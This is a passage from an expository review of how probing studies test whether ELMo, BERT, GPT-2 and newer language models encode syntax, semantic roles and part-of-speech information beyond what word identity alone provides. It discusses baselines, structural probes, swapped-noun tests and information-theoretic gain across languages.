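The probes used compressed vectors, so these scores can be up to five points below the best available. For ELMo, context adds 7 points to accuracy at naming the relation and 47 points at finding the head. Words alone find the head 37% of the time, well above the roughly 5% expected from guessing among about 20 candidates, because some pairs of words are far more plausible than others.

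A probe finds heads more accurately from BERT's input layer than from ELMo's, but labels relations slightly less accurately. BERT's advantage at finding heads probably comes from position information again, which also lets a probe distinguish two occurrences of "the" in the same sentence.

### Judging one candidate head at a time

Arc prediction, the head-finding test from Liu and colleagues, is easier because the probe only has to tell true heads from random words, one pair at a time. The table compares it on the Penn Treebank with arc classification, where the probe names the relation.

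| Vectors | Arc prediction | Arc classification |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 74.1% | 77.5% |
| ELMo, input layer | 78.3% | 82.1% |
| BERT-base, input layer | 83.0% | 83.5% |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| BERT-base, best layer | 88.8% | 95.9% |
| BERT-large, best layer | 89.6% | 96.2% |

Guessing gets 50% on arc prediction, so GloVe's two scores are less alike than they look. On arc prediction, GloVe covers slightly less than half the distance from guessing to a perfect score, and ELMo's first contextual layer covers 78% of it.

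Context seems to help more with naming a dependency relation than with finding a head, measured by relative error reduction. Moving from GloVe to ELMo's first contextual layer removes 83% of the errors on arc classification and 58% on arc prediction. This appears to contradict the results of Hernandez and Andreas, but the yes/no format of arc prediction makes finding a head much easier for word vectors. A random word is often an implausible head, such as an article, and a probe can reject it without any information about the sentence.

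To choose a head from the whole sentence, a probe must reject every wrong candidate. In a 20-word sentence, each word except the main verb has 19 possible heads, 18 of them wrong. If GloVe's 26% error rate applied equally to true and false pairs, the probe would accept about five wrong heads per word. With ELMo's 11% error rate, it would still accept about two. A probe can therefore score 74% on separate pairs and still produce very poor trees.

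### A distance that stands for a tree

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested whether a probe could recover the whole dependency tree, which links each word to its head. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Hewitt's (2019) blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The word "was" is four links from "store", the word just before it, but only one link from "chef", which is six positions away.

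The structural probe learns a matrix B that transforms the word vectors so that the squared distance between two words approximates their tree distance:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖².

Training chooses the B that minimises

Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |,

where d_T is the true tree distance and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences, which contain many more pairs, from dominating the result.

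Hewitt and Manning turned the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words, without loops, with the smallest total distance. The main measure is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of true links that appear in this tree. It ignores punctuation, the direction of each link and the name of the relation. If a sentence has nine true links and the probe recovers six, its UUAS is 67%.

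This method penalises static vectors heavily when a sentence repeats a word. Both copies have the same vector (h_i = h_j), so the predicted distance between them is zero whatever B is, and the minimum spanning tree joins them. In "yesterday the dog chased the cat", the two articles are four links apart in the true tree. One of the predicted tree's five links joins them directly, so the probe can recover at most four of the five true links.

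Hewitt and Manning compared the contextual layers with four baselines on the Penn Treebank:

- The left-to-right chain links every word to the next one and ignores the words themselves.
- ELMo's layer zero provides the word vectors alone.
- The distance-weighted average replaces each layer-zero vector with an average over the whole sentence, in which a word d positions away has weight 1/2^d.
- The random-context baseline passes the layer-zero vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, the same size as ELMo's.

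They trained a second probe to use the squared length of each word's transformed vector to predict the word's depth, which is the number of links between it and the root of the tree. The table shows how often this probe predicted the smallest depth for the root, which is usually the main verb. The correlations compare predicted with true distances and depths.

| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found | Depth correlation |
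|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo, layer zero | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Distance-weighted average | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Random context | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

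Layer zero recovers only about a quarter of the links, 22 percentage points fewer than a chain that links each word to the next, regardless of what the words are. The chain does well because about half of English dependencies join neighbouring words. Layer zero is still better than chance, since a tree drawn at random over n words contains any given link with probability 2/n, or 10% for a 20-word sentence.

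The result is different for depth, where layer zero identifies the root in 54.3% of sentences and the chain in 2.9%. A word's usual depth depends a good deal on its part of speech, since verbs tend to be near the top of the tree and articles near the bottom. Word vectors can therefore contain much more information about how deep a word is than about which words it is linked to.

### How much of the gain comes from training

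ELMo's first contextual layer beats layer zero by 50.2 points of UUAS, but very crude forms of context produce much of that gain. The distance-weighted average adds 24.9 points to layer zero. It makes neighbouring words more alike, because their averages combine mostly the same word vectors, and it gives the two copies of "the" different vectors. The probe can then link neighbouring words, roughly as the chain does.

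The random recurrent layer adds 33.0 points, about two thirds of ELMo's gain, and ELMo's training adds the other 17.2. In edge probing, by contrast, the learned weights provided over 70% of ELMo's improvement. The proportions probably differ because layer zero lacks word-order information, which even random mixing supplies, and a probe needs that information much more when its input doesn't specify which words belong together.

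For tree recovery, comparing a model only with layer zero greatly overstates what the model has learned about syntax. The random-context baseline is a fairer comparison, and ELMo and BERT still outperform it. ELMo's first contextual layer makes 43% fewer errors than this baseline, and BERT-large's layer 15 makes 56% fewer. When Hewitt and Manning inspected the baseline's trees, they found mostly chains with simple deviations.

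The low score of layer zero served another purpose in their argument. A powerful probe might learn to parse by itself from any vectors that identify the words, and its success would then be weak evidence about the model. The structural probe clearly cannot do this with ELMo's layer zero. But 26.8% is the score of word vectors under one restrictive method, not a limit on what someone could infer about the tree from the words and their order.

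The choice of method affects the contextual scores too. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, compared the structural probe with a more conventional parser that had the same small set of parameters. The parser had a higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, including English, where the difference was 11.1 points. Some links that the structural probe missed could therefore be recovered from the same vectors.

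### Replacing the words with invented ones

Lexical baselines represent words without their sentence context. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) instead kept the grammar of each sentence and removed the meaning of many of its words. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

They started from the test sentences of the English Web Treebank and a list of pronounceable non-words. They used hand-written rules to add regular English endings to the non-words, producing 1,361 word forms. They then replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a non-word of the same grammatical form, if they had one. "The dogs chase a ball" could become "the prooms flinth a sked". Articles, prepositions and other function words stayed the same, and so did the correct tree.

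Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on ordinary sentences and used the invented words only in the test. They applied the probes to the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They scored the structural probe by the correlation between true and predicted distances. The perceptron probe learns distances whose minimum spanning tree matches the correct tree, and they scored it by UUAS.

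Their baselines included each model's layer zero and a combination of fastText vectors with BERT's position vectors. Two more, the left-to-right chain and a majority tree, ignored the words. The majority tree was built for each sentence length from the pairs of positions most often linked in the training data. Each of these two gets the same score on both versions of the test, because replacing words changes neither the positions nor the trees.

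All three models did worse on the invented words with both probes:

- With the perceptron probe, the three models lost an average of 15.4 points of UUAS. All of them stayed above the baselines, and BERT still led the fastText and position baseline by 20.4 points.
- With the structural probe, BERT's lead over the majority tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, a reduction of 53%. RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017, or 77%.
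- GPT-2's correlation with the structural probe fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 of the left-to-right chain.

Since the majority tree's score is fixed, BERT's correlation fell by 0.041 and RoBERTa's by 0.057. Both drops are small on a scale where the chain already reaches 0.584, though they look much larger as shares of a lead. The loss of 15.4 points of UUAS is easier to interpret, because about one link in seven was no longer recovered.

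The drop suggests that the probes rely partly on what words mean, even when they are given contextual vectors. Layer zero can still perform poorly, because word meaning can be informative only in combination with the rest of the sentence. In "ate pasta with a fork", "with" attaches to "ate", while in "ate pasta with cheese" it attaches to "pasta". Word order makes both heads plausible, and the correct one depends on the meaning of "fork" or "cheese". Subtracting a layer-zero score would not remove this contribution from word meaning, since a probe on separate word vectors cannot use it.

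The whole drop should not be attributed to meaning, however, because an ordinary verb also carries grammatical information that an invented verb lacks, such as whether it takes an object. In addition, when a model split a word into pieces, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the vector of the first piece. Invented words probably split more often than common ones, which would give the probe less familiar vectors for reasons unrelated to syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell warn that the weakness may lie in the probes rather than the models. They say a proper test would also train the probes on invented words, but they did not have enough of these words to do so.

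Their broader objection is that a probe can gain a good deal from the typical shapes of trees when the score ignores labels and directions. A five-word sentence has only 5³ = 125 possible trees without labels or directions, and some are far more common than others. With directions and 36 possible labels, it has just over a billion.

### Word distance in newer models

Structural-probe studies from 2025 and 2026 have focused more on word distance than on layer zero. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large. One of their baselines predicted the syntactic distance between two words from how far apart they were in the sentence, plus a little random noise. The probes did far better than this baseline, so the advantage over a chain also holds for these larger models.

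The probes were nevertheless strongly biased toward linking nearby words. In simple test sentences, adverbs between the subject and verb (as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves") lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points when the subject and verb were three words apart. With a phrase such as "the mouse by the cat moves", the probe often linked the verb to "cat" as well as "mouse", and wrong analyses outnumbered correct ones. BERT-large did somewhat better on these sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the training data contributed to the bias, because most of its dependencies join adjacent words.

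They also found that a word's predictability in its context had little effect on whether the probe recovered its links, and took this to suggest that probes should work well on nonsensical sentences. The test with invented words suggests otherwise. The two results may be compatible, because a surprising word in ordinary text is still one whose meaning and grammar the model has learned.

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, tested five models on the Penn Treebank. The best layer of BERT-base recovered 81.5% of links, followed by DeBERTa-v3-base (78.8%), GPT-J-6B (78.3%), GPT-2 (77.6%) and ModernBERT-base (76.2%). All five are at least 27 points above the 48.9% that the chain scored in the original study, which used a different part of the treebank. GPT-J scored lower than BERT-base despite being more than 50 times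 its size, so a larger model doesn't necessarily give better trees under this probe.

As a control, Vigneaux and colleagues used a version of RoBERTa trained on text whose words had been shuffled within each sentence. Its UUAS was between 8.4% and 9.3% at every depth, including the input layer. They conclude that information about which words occur together is not enough to recover trees. But random trees would also score about 9%, whereas ELMo's layer zero reached 26.8% with no position information. The shuffled model's input vectors should still identify the words, so the loss of word order does not easily explain a score this low.

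Their analysis of individual relations gives better evidence that words matter. For each of 42 relations, they measured how varied its heads were, using fastText vectors to judge similarity:

H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z(x, y) p(y).

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's heads that are the word x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. H is low when a relation has few distinct heads or its heads are similar. With the distance between the words held constant, each additional bit of H was associated with a drop of 8 percentage points in the share of links recovered from BERT-base, and of 6 to 8 points in the other models. H and distance together explained between 61% and 75% of the variation among relations. This is a correlation over a small number of relations, and heads that vary in meaning may also vary in part of speech. Still, the probes recovered more of a relation's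 links when its heads were similar, which is hard to reconcile with a representation of syntax that doesn't depend on the particular words.

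## Semantic and grammatical roles when the words alone suggest an answer

A reader who sees only the words "chop", "chef" and "onion" can guess that the chef chopped the onion, because that is what usually happens. The guess covers two kinds of role. A grammatical role is a noun's place in the clause, such as subject or object. A semantic role is its part in the event, such as agent or patient (the one affected). The subject is the agent in "the chef chopped the onion" but the patient in the passive "the onion was chopped by the chef".

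Gildea and Jurafsky (2002), in *Automatic Labeling of Semantic Roles*, measured how accurately words alone predict semantic roles. They counted how often each role occurred with each predicate and each head word (the main word of an argument, such as "onion" in "the large onion"), and predicted the most frequent role. The predicate alone gave the right role about 41% of the time. When the predicate and head word had occurred together in the training data, the prediction was right about 87% of the time, but only 56% of the test arguments had such a combination. The combined counts therefore gave the right role for just under half of all arguments. Static embeddings can help with some of the unseen combinations, since the vectors for "dice" and "shallot" are similar to those for "chop" and "onion".

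### How often the words are enough

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) gave people the same task in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*. The researchers took verbs with their subjects and objects from real sentences, removed grammatical endings and shuffled the nouns. English speakers picked the right noun as the agent in 88% to 90% of cases across four runs of the experiment, and Russian speakers did so in 87%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

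As a static-embedding baseline for grammatical role, they then trained a small neural network to predict which of two nouns was the subject, given fastText vectors for the verb and the two nouns in random order. Its median accuracy was 87% across 42 annotated corpora in 30 languages, and it scored between 82% and 91% on the three English corpora. The network received inflected word forms, so case endings helped it in some languages. English nouns have no such endings, but subject-verb agreement could still occasionally help.

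Mahowald and colleagues conclude that word order and other grammatical cues are necessary in at most 10% to 15% of these clauses. Pronouns lower the figure further, since forms such as "I" and "them" mark their grammatical role. With pronouns included, they estimate that word order is redundant in about 95% of English transitive clauses.

People made the most mistakes on clauses with an inanimate subject and an animate object, as in "shops have owners". Only 48 of the 1,090 English items were of this kind, while 436 had an animate subject and an inanimate object, as in "guys cooked food". Even in the harder clauses, the verb can help people identify the subject. Given "baffled", "map" and "traveler", most people would pick "map", although travelers are more often agents than maps are.

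### Nouns in their less likely role

A contextual probe may therefore score well on ordinary clauses by using little more than the nouns. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) dealt with this by separating the clauses where the noun suggests the right answer from those where it suggests the wrong one.

Their probe was an MLP that received the vector of one noun and predicted whether it was the subject or the object of a transitive verb. They trained a separate probe for each layer of BERT and GPT-2, using 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary annotated sentences. Another probe, the lexical baseline, used the models' word vectors before the position vectors were added. A test noun counted as prototypical if this baseline predicted its true role and as non-prototypical otherwise, so by definition the baseline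 scores 100% on prototypical nouns and 0% on the others.

On prototypical nouns, the probes were accurate from layer zero onward. On non-prototypical nouns, probes on the early layers mostly predicted the role that the noun suggested. Accuracy rose gradually over the first half of the network, and the probes became reliable only after the middle layers. The average over all nouns hid this change almost completely, because most nouns are prototypical and so the average was high at every layer.

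An average can hide a lot, as this invented example shows. Suppose a lexical baseline is right about 88% of nouns and wrong about the other 12%, and two contextual probes have the following accuracies.

| | Where the baseline is right (88%) | Where the baseline is wrong (12%) | All nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical baseline | 100% | 0% | 88.0% |
| Probe A | 98% | 50% | 92.2% |
| Probe B | 92% | 94% | 92.2% |

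Both probes beat the baseline by 4.2 points in average accuracy, but probe A does no better than chance when the noun is misleading, while probe B gets the role right almost regardless of the noun. The second column shows this difference.

Using the baseline's mistakes to select the hard cases has a weakness. The baseline was trained on fewer than 2,000 nouns, so some of its mistakes must be noise rather than signs that a noun is in an unusual role. Another probe could get those nouns right without using the sentence, which could explain part of the rise in later layers. Other words in the sentence could also explain part of it. In "the onion made the chef cry", both nouns are in their less likely role, but a list of the words is enough to work out what happened.

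### The same words in both roles

Papadimitriou and colleagues removed both problems by swapping subjects and objects. They searched for verbs whose subject and direct object were both nouns rather than pronouns, were both singular or both plural, and were not part of a compound or a full name. They then swapped the two nouns and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, so "The chef chopped the onion" became "The onion chopped the chef". The test included both versions.

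A predictor that knows only the noun must give "onion" the same role in both sentences, and exactly one of those answers is right. If ŷ(w) is the role it predicts for noun w, its accuracy on the pair is

½ · [ŷ(w) = subject] + ½ · [ŷ(w) = object] = ½,

where each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The baseline is therefore 50% however good the word vectors are. The same holds for a predictor that knows every word in the sentence but not their order, since the two versions contain the same words. Anything above 50% has to come from order.

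The probes came from the previous experiment, so they had been trained only on ordinary sentences. In the higher layers they classified both the original and the swapped sentences with high accuracy, and their predictions for the same noun differed clearly between the two positions. Results were similar for GPT-2 and BERT. The vectors in the higher layers therefore carry information about a noun's role in the particular sentence, even when the words alone suggest the opposite role.

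Word order could still matter only through a noun's rough position, because English subjects tend to come earlier in the sentence than objects. To check this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested probes on sentences whose words they had shuffled locally, moving none by more than two places, so that each noun kept its rough position. The probes remained accurate on prototypical nouns but fell to about chance on non-prototypical ones, so rough position is not enough.

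This control is less decisive than it looks, for two reasons. First, moving words by two places can swap the subject and object in a short clause such as "dogs chase cats", so the shuffling sometimes destroys the order it was meant to preserve. Second, "about chance" is about 50%, on nouns for which the lexical baseline scores 0%, so the probes on shuffled text must have gained something over the baseline, perhaps from the verb or only from making different random mistakes.

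### What swapped sentences cost

A drawback of this design is that the swapped sentences are strange, such as "A hand raises her girl" in the test set. The procedure moves only the two nouns and leaves their modifiers in place, so in another sentence an "Assistant Wikinews" gives an interview. Others are barely grammatical, such as one about waiting for the inches to become a few plants tall.

The oddity of swapped sentences makes failures harder to interpret than successes. If a probe gets a swapped sentence right, the oddity hardly weakens the result, because the probe could not have found the answer from the words alone. If it gets one wrong, the model may have failed to represent the role, or the unusual input may have produced vectors that a probe trained on ordinary sentences cannot decode. The Jabberwocky test, which used sentences with invented words, had the same ambiguity. Success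 on swapped sentences also does not show how much a model relies on word order in ordinary text, where it seldom needs to.

In a reversible sentence such as "the lawyer saved the author", either person could plausibly have saved the other, so swapping them produces another normal sentence. The words no longer favor either answer, and a word-only predictor still scores 50% on the pair. But reversible sentences cannot test whether grammar overrides a strong expectation.

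### How the choice of role labels changes the result

Semantic roles have no single agreed set of labels, and the sets differ in how predictable their labels are from the verb alone. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) compared four of these sets in *A Matter of Framing*.

- **PropBank** numbers the core roles from Arg0 to Arg5 and uses the same numbers for every verb. Arg0 is roughly the agent and Arg1 roughly the patient, but the meaning of the higher numbers depends on the verb and its sense.
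- **VerbNet** has about 30 roles with general definitions, such as Agent, Beneficiary and Instrument. It groups verbs into classes, and each class allows its own selection of roles.
- **FrameNet** groups predicates into frames, which are types of situation, and gives each frame its own list of roles. The frame for buying has Buyer, Seller and Money.
- **Semantic proto-roles** replace the single label with eleven ratings of properties such as awareness or change of location.

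FrameNet ties its labels to particular verbs most tightly. Each frame allows only a small part of the label inventory, so the word "buy" rules out nearly all of the labels even without information about the argument. VerbNet ties labels to verbs more loosely, through its verb classes. PropBank's labels are available to all verbs, so the verb excludes far fewer of them, and the proto-role ratings apply to every argument of every verb.

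The same English sentences have all three sets of categorical labels, so Kuznetsov and Gurevych could change the labels and keep the text. They used multilingual BERT and a linear probe that received the first word piece of the predicate and of the argument. They repeated the comparison on a smaller German corpus.

| Labels | Number of labels, English / German | Probe accuracy, English / German |
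|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 / 10 | 96% / 71% |
| VerbNet | 23 / 29 | 94% / 73% |
| FrameNet | 189 / 300 | 92% / 59% |

In English, accuracy is only four points lower with 189 labels than with 5. This small drop is much less surprising if the verb narrows the choice to a handful of labels than if the probe has to choose among all 189 each time. The study has no lexical baseline, so it doesn't show how close to 92% a probe on the two words alone would get. German accuracy is lower for all three, which Kuznetsov and Gurevych attribute to the German data having less than a quarter as many labelled arguments.

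Their main evidence comes from the layer weights that the probe learned, one set for the predicate and another for the argument. A larger weight means that the probe relied more on that layer. For the argument, the probe relied mostly on the layers it also used for dependency labels, whichever set of role labels it predicted. For the predicate, it used those same layers with English PropBank, but with VerbNet and FrameNet it used the lower layers, which it also used to identify the word itself.

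Comparing the two PropBanks supports the idea that ties between verbs and labels cause this difference. The German roles use PropBank's numbers, but they were converted from FrameNet labels in a way that kept the numbering consistent within each frame. The German probe drew on the lower, lexical layers for the predicate, as it did for FrameNet. Layer weights are indirect evidence, since a probe may give one layer more weight when another would work almost as well. Still, the pattern suggests that the share of the score a lexical baseline recovers would depend on the labels used. For example, the 16-point gap that ELMo showed on semantic roles in edge probing was measured with PropBank-style labels and may not hold for FrameNet.

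Proto-roles raise a related problem because some ratings describe the participant more than the event. A chef is sentient in any sentence, but whether the chef acted on purpose depends on what happened. Kuznetsov and Gurevych predicted each rating separately and found the smallest mean squared error, 0.47, for sentience and the largest, 1.29, for whether the participant exists as a physical object. They took the lower errors as evidence that BERT encodes those properties. It is hard to tell how much of that encoding depends on context without knowing the error of a probe on the noun alone, or the error from always predicting the average rating.

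### Role probing on language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of roles in language models have mostly used untrained networks or controlled sentences for comparison, rather than static embeddings. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small Transformers from scratch on Wikipedia text, the largest with 57 million parameters excluding embeddings. Their probe received a question such as "Who took a walk?" followed by a sentence, and predicted where the answer started and ended. The score is an F1 based on word overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

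The baseline was a randomly initialised Transformer of the same size. In the main comparison, the word embeddings of both the trained and the untrained model could be tuned to the task. A stricter version also froze the embeddings, except the one for the marker between question and sentence.

| F1 | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers, adjustable embeddings | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
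| Trained layers, adjustable embeddings | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Untrained layers, frozen embeddings | 24.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Trained layers, frozen embeddings | 23.9 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 31.6 |

With adjustable embeddings, training the layers raises scores by 12 to 19 points. With frozen embeddings, the advantage nearly disappears in the two smaller models and is 2.7 and 3.6 points in the larger ones. Most of the original gap therefore depended on adapting the word vectors to the task. Griffiths and Musolesi argue that the frozen-embedding test is too strict for the small models, because they have to learn everything about the format through a single marker.

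They also probed each layer separately, and the input layer scored about 10 points below the layers above it. The input-layer probe is the closest thing in the study to a lexical baseline, but it is a very weak one. The probe reads the vectors of the words in the sentence, and at the input layer those vectors contain nothing about the question, so it has to mark the same answer whether the question is who took a walk or where.

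Since word embeddings stay the same when the words change places, Griffiths and Musolesi infer that the Transformer's attention must compute the roles. Attention does have to combine the question with the sentence, but on ordinary text it could do so by matching "who" with the only person mentioned, which requires no information about who acted on whom. Testing the same probe on swapped sentences would distinguish these possibilities.

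Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used reversible sentences with BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They first measured how similar the models' sentence vectors were. In all four models, "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to "the author saved the lawyer" than to "the author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning as the first sentence. People rated the two sentences with the same meaning as more similar.

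Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax shapes these vectors more than semantic roles do, but word overlap would produce the same ordering. The reversed sentence has exactly the same words as the original, whereas the passive adds "was" and "by", so an average of static word vectors would also place the reversed sentence closer to the original than the passive.

Their second experiment better controls for word cues. They wrote 50 sets of sentences about giving, each with 12 grammatical constructions and both assignments of giver and receiver. They trained a classifier to decide whether two sentences had the same assignment, then tested it on constructions it had not seen in training. Since both assignments use the same words, a word-only baseline would score exactly 50%. The classifiers mostly scored below 60%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged between 59% and 67%, but ranged from 32%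 to 99.5% depending on which constructions were held out.

These low scores come from a single vector for the whole sentence, taken at BERT's special sentence token or at the final full stop. Papadimitriou and colleagues probed the nouns themselves, which are more likely to carry information about their own roles. Denning and colleagues also found an attention head in BERT whose weights between the content words identified matching assignments 79% of the time. The information was evidently in the model, even though the sentence vector hardly reflected it.

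Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, also contrast pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. They trace which components of a model produce the difference in its behaviour, and attribute 89% to 92% of the effect to just 28 components. Between 24% and 51% of the components recur across models of different sizes. These percentages show where a model processes roles but do not measure how often it gets a role right, so they cannot be compared with the accuracy of a lexical baseline.

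## Part-of-speech and dependency labels in eleven languages

Most of the comparisons so far used English text and measured the gap between static word vectors and contextual representations in accuracy or F1. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues measured it in bits across eleven languages. For part-of-speech labels, static fastText vectors matched or beat multilingual BERT in six of them. Pimentel and colleagues also argued that a perfect version of their measurement would reveal facts only about the language, not about BERT.

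### Measuring uncertainty in bits

The entropy of a label T is the average uncertainty about it before any evidence:

H(T) = −Σ_t p(t) log₂ p(t).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 16 equally likely tags has an entropy of 4 bits. The 16 English part-of-speech tags in this study have an entropy of 3.61 bits, because some tags are much more common than others.

Conditional entropy, H(T | X), is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

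I(T; X) = H(T) − H(T | X).

For example, if we treat the ten test tokens of the invented corpus as the whole language, there are five nouns, two verbs, two adjectives and an auxiliary, so H(T) = 1.76 bits. The word type determines the label of every token except the three occurrences of "love", which is a verb twice and a noun once. Each of these occurrences leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty, which averages to 0.28 bits over all ten tokens. The word type therefore provides about 1.5 bits of information about the label, and the rest of the sentence provides the remaining 0.28.

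With real vectors nobody knows the true probabilities, so researchers estimate them with a probe. The probe gives each label t a probability q(t | r) based on the vector r. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over the correct labels in the test data, and it has two parts:

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q).

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so, apart from sampling noise, a probe can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the probe with the lowest cross-entropy, however complex it is. This contradicted the common advice to prefer simple probes because a complex probe could learn the task itself.

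### Control functions and gain

To separate context from words, Pimentel and colleagues introduced the control function, written c. It takes a contextual vector, works out which word type the vector belongs to, and returns a fixed vector for that type. In practice the researcher already knows the word, so the first step is unnecessary and the probe simply receives the fixed vector. The gain is the extra information in the contextual vector:

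G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

H(T) cancels, which leaves the uncertainty about T given the word vector minus the uncertainty about T given the contextual vector. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this is the same procedure as subtracting a baseline probe's score, with cross-entropy as the score.

Pimentel and colleagues offered control functions as an alternative to control tasks, which assign each word type a random label. Because "love" always has the same label in a control task, the task removes the ambiguity that makes context useful. The ideal solution is a lookup table with a fallback for unseen words. A researcher who prefers probes that do badly on control tasks is therefore choosing probes that are bad at memorising words. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also have to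 memorise words to learn a language.

### What the probes found

The study used Universal Dependencies, a collection of annotated texts that share one set of grammatical labels. The languages were Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. Multilingual BERT provided the contextual vectors for all of them, while each language had its own set of fastText vectors. For the one-hot baseline, each word type in the training data had its own vector, which started out random and changed during training.

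For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLP probes with randomly chosen sizes, depths and other settings, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on the test data. For dependency labels, the probe received the concatenated vectors of the word and its head.

The first table shows part-of-speech results for seven of the languages. All values except the training token counts are in bits, and lower values in the one-hot, fastText and BERT columns mean less uncertainty remains. The gain is BERT's advantage over fastText, calculated before rounding.

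| Language | Training tokens | H(T) | One-hot | fastText | BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 |
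| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

The second table gives the same measurements for dependency labels.

| Language | H(T) | One-hot | fastText | BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.48 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 4.17 | 1.50 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Czech | 4.24 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Finnish | 4.42 | 1.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Turkish | 3.95 | 2.01 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
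| Tamil | 3.78 | 2.44 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| Marathi | 4.01 | 2.26 | 1.65 | 1.39 | 0.26 |

On dependency labels, BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, but the margin varied widely. The Marathi results are the least reliable, because the part-of-speech test had only 412 tokens. BERT's accuracy on that test was 83% and fastText's was 79%, a difference of about 16 tokens.

### Two percentages from the same gain

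Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at most 12% more information about these labels than a simple baseline. That figure comes from English dependency labels and is correct as a share of the total uncertainty, but the same gain is more than half of the uncertainty that remained after using fastText.

| English | Part of speech | Dependency labels |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 3.61 bits | 4.48 bits |
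| Left by fastText | 0.39 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Left by BERT | 0.23 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Gain | 0.16 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Gain as a share of the total | 4% | 12% |
| Gain as a share of what fastText left | 41% | 55% |

The two percentages differ because words alone remove most of the uncertainty. On English dependency labels, fastText accounted for 3.48 of the 4.48 bits. The remaining bit is 22% of the total, so even an error-free probe could have gained at most 22%. On part of speech, the limit was 11%. The phrase "12% more information" is slightly misleading because it sounds like a comparison with fastText. BERT provides 4.03 bits to fastText's 3.48, which is 16% more.

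The second percentage is the better guide to what context adds because it is close to relative error reduction. BERT raised English part-of-speech accuracy from 90% to 95% and dependency accuracy from 78% to 91%, removing 50% and 59% of the errors.

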